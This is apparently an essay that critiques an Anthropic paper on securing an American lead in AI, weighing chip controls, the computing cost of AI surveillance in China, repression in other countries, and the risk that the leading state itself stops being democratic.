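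Chinese officials reject the idea that one group of countries should lead. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed drawing "ideological lines" to stop others from developing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Countries that can't make advanced chips have good reason to share this complaint. But a government that insists every country has the right to choose its own path can also use that principle to dismiss criticism of its surveillance.

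Chinese officials and state media also tend to describe the chip controls as futile, while people in the industry say the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips may exaggerate the harm, but officials have at least as much reason to understate it.

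### Would an American lead limit repression in China?

The case for an American lead combines claims about repression in China, in other countries and in the United States, any of which could be true without the others.

The claim about China is weak because what a government can do to its own people depends on how good its AI is, not on whether another country's is better. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets the capabilities of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. That delay would help people who would otherwise be in prison, but it wouldn't stop China from getting those capabilities.

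Chip controls could also limit how much AI China can run, but reading people's messages does not take much computing power. If a billion people each sent 50 messages a day, and each message had about 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), the total would be a trillion tokens a day. In May 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance's models were already processing more than 16 trillion a day. The police could also use a million tokens to investigate each of ten million suspects, which would take 10 trillion tokens in total, less than ByteDance's models processed in a day then. The most capable models need more computing power per token, and video needs far more than text, so a shortage of chips could slow some kinds of surveillance. But officials decide who gets scarce chips, and they are unlikely to put the police last.

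An American lead in AI might give Washington something to bargain with. Anthropic expects a lead to encourage Chinese cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but does not list political prisoners or surveillance. An overwhelming lead could also make repression worse. Artabe and colleagues found that governments repress more when they face a greater foreign threat, and Beijing would probably see such a lead as a threat. It already restricts its AI researchers' travel for fear of losing what they know.

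### Would it limit repression in other countries?

The claim about other countries has better support. Boix's and Gunitsky's findings suggest that a democracy without a serious rival is freer to care how foreign governments treat their people. Chip controls might also leave China with less equipment to export. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, China can sell older chips abroad because it meets its own needs with American ones.

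American suppliers can also switch off AI that they run on their own servers, but not a Chinese model that a customer has downloaded. They would need a reason to do so, however, and US companies have also sold surveillance AI to many countries. A government competing for customers may also prefer not to ask how they use the product.

Even in the favourable scenario, Chinese companies would keep a small group of autocracies as customers. The policy would therefore do least for people in those countries, who are among the most likely to face AI-enabled repression. Their rulers could also keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

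### What if the leader stops being a democracy?

In its paper, Anthropic argues that democratically elected governments should be responsible for AI. It says it is concerned about any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI, but it does not discuss what would happen if the leading country stopped being a democracy. Anthropic published the paper while suing the US government, after a dispute in which it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

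Whoever takes over a state also gains its lead in AI. Hitler took over a major industrial power in 1933 without having to conquer it. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarians taking over an already powerful country is perhaps the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. A large lead would make such a takeover worse, since no foreign state could easily resist the new rulers, and their success might inspire imitators, as Germany's did in the 1930s. Even without such a takeover, an elected government can use AI against an unpopular minority and still win the next election.

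Suppose a large lead makes the world 10 units better if the leading state stays democratic, but 40 units worse if that state becomes repressive. The lead is then worth having only if the chance of the state becoming repressive is below one in five. Someone who thinks American democracy is secure will put the chance far below that, but the race can raise it by encouraging secrecy, emergency powers and concentrated control over AI. The leading state would have to stay democratic for as long as the lead lasted, and Anthropic hopes the lead will keep growing.

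Sharing the lead among several democracies would reduce this risk. They already share it to some extent, because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. An American government that used AI to repress its own citizens would need both companies. But ASML's machines use light sources made in San Diego, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, so neither company could easily refuse to supply it.
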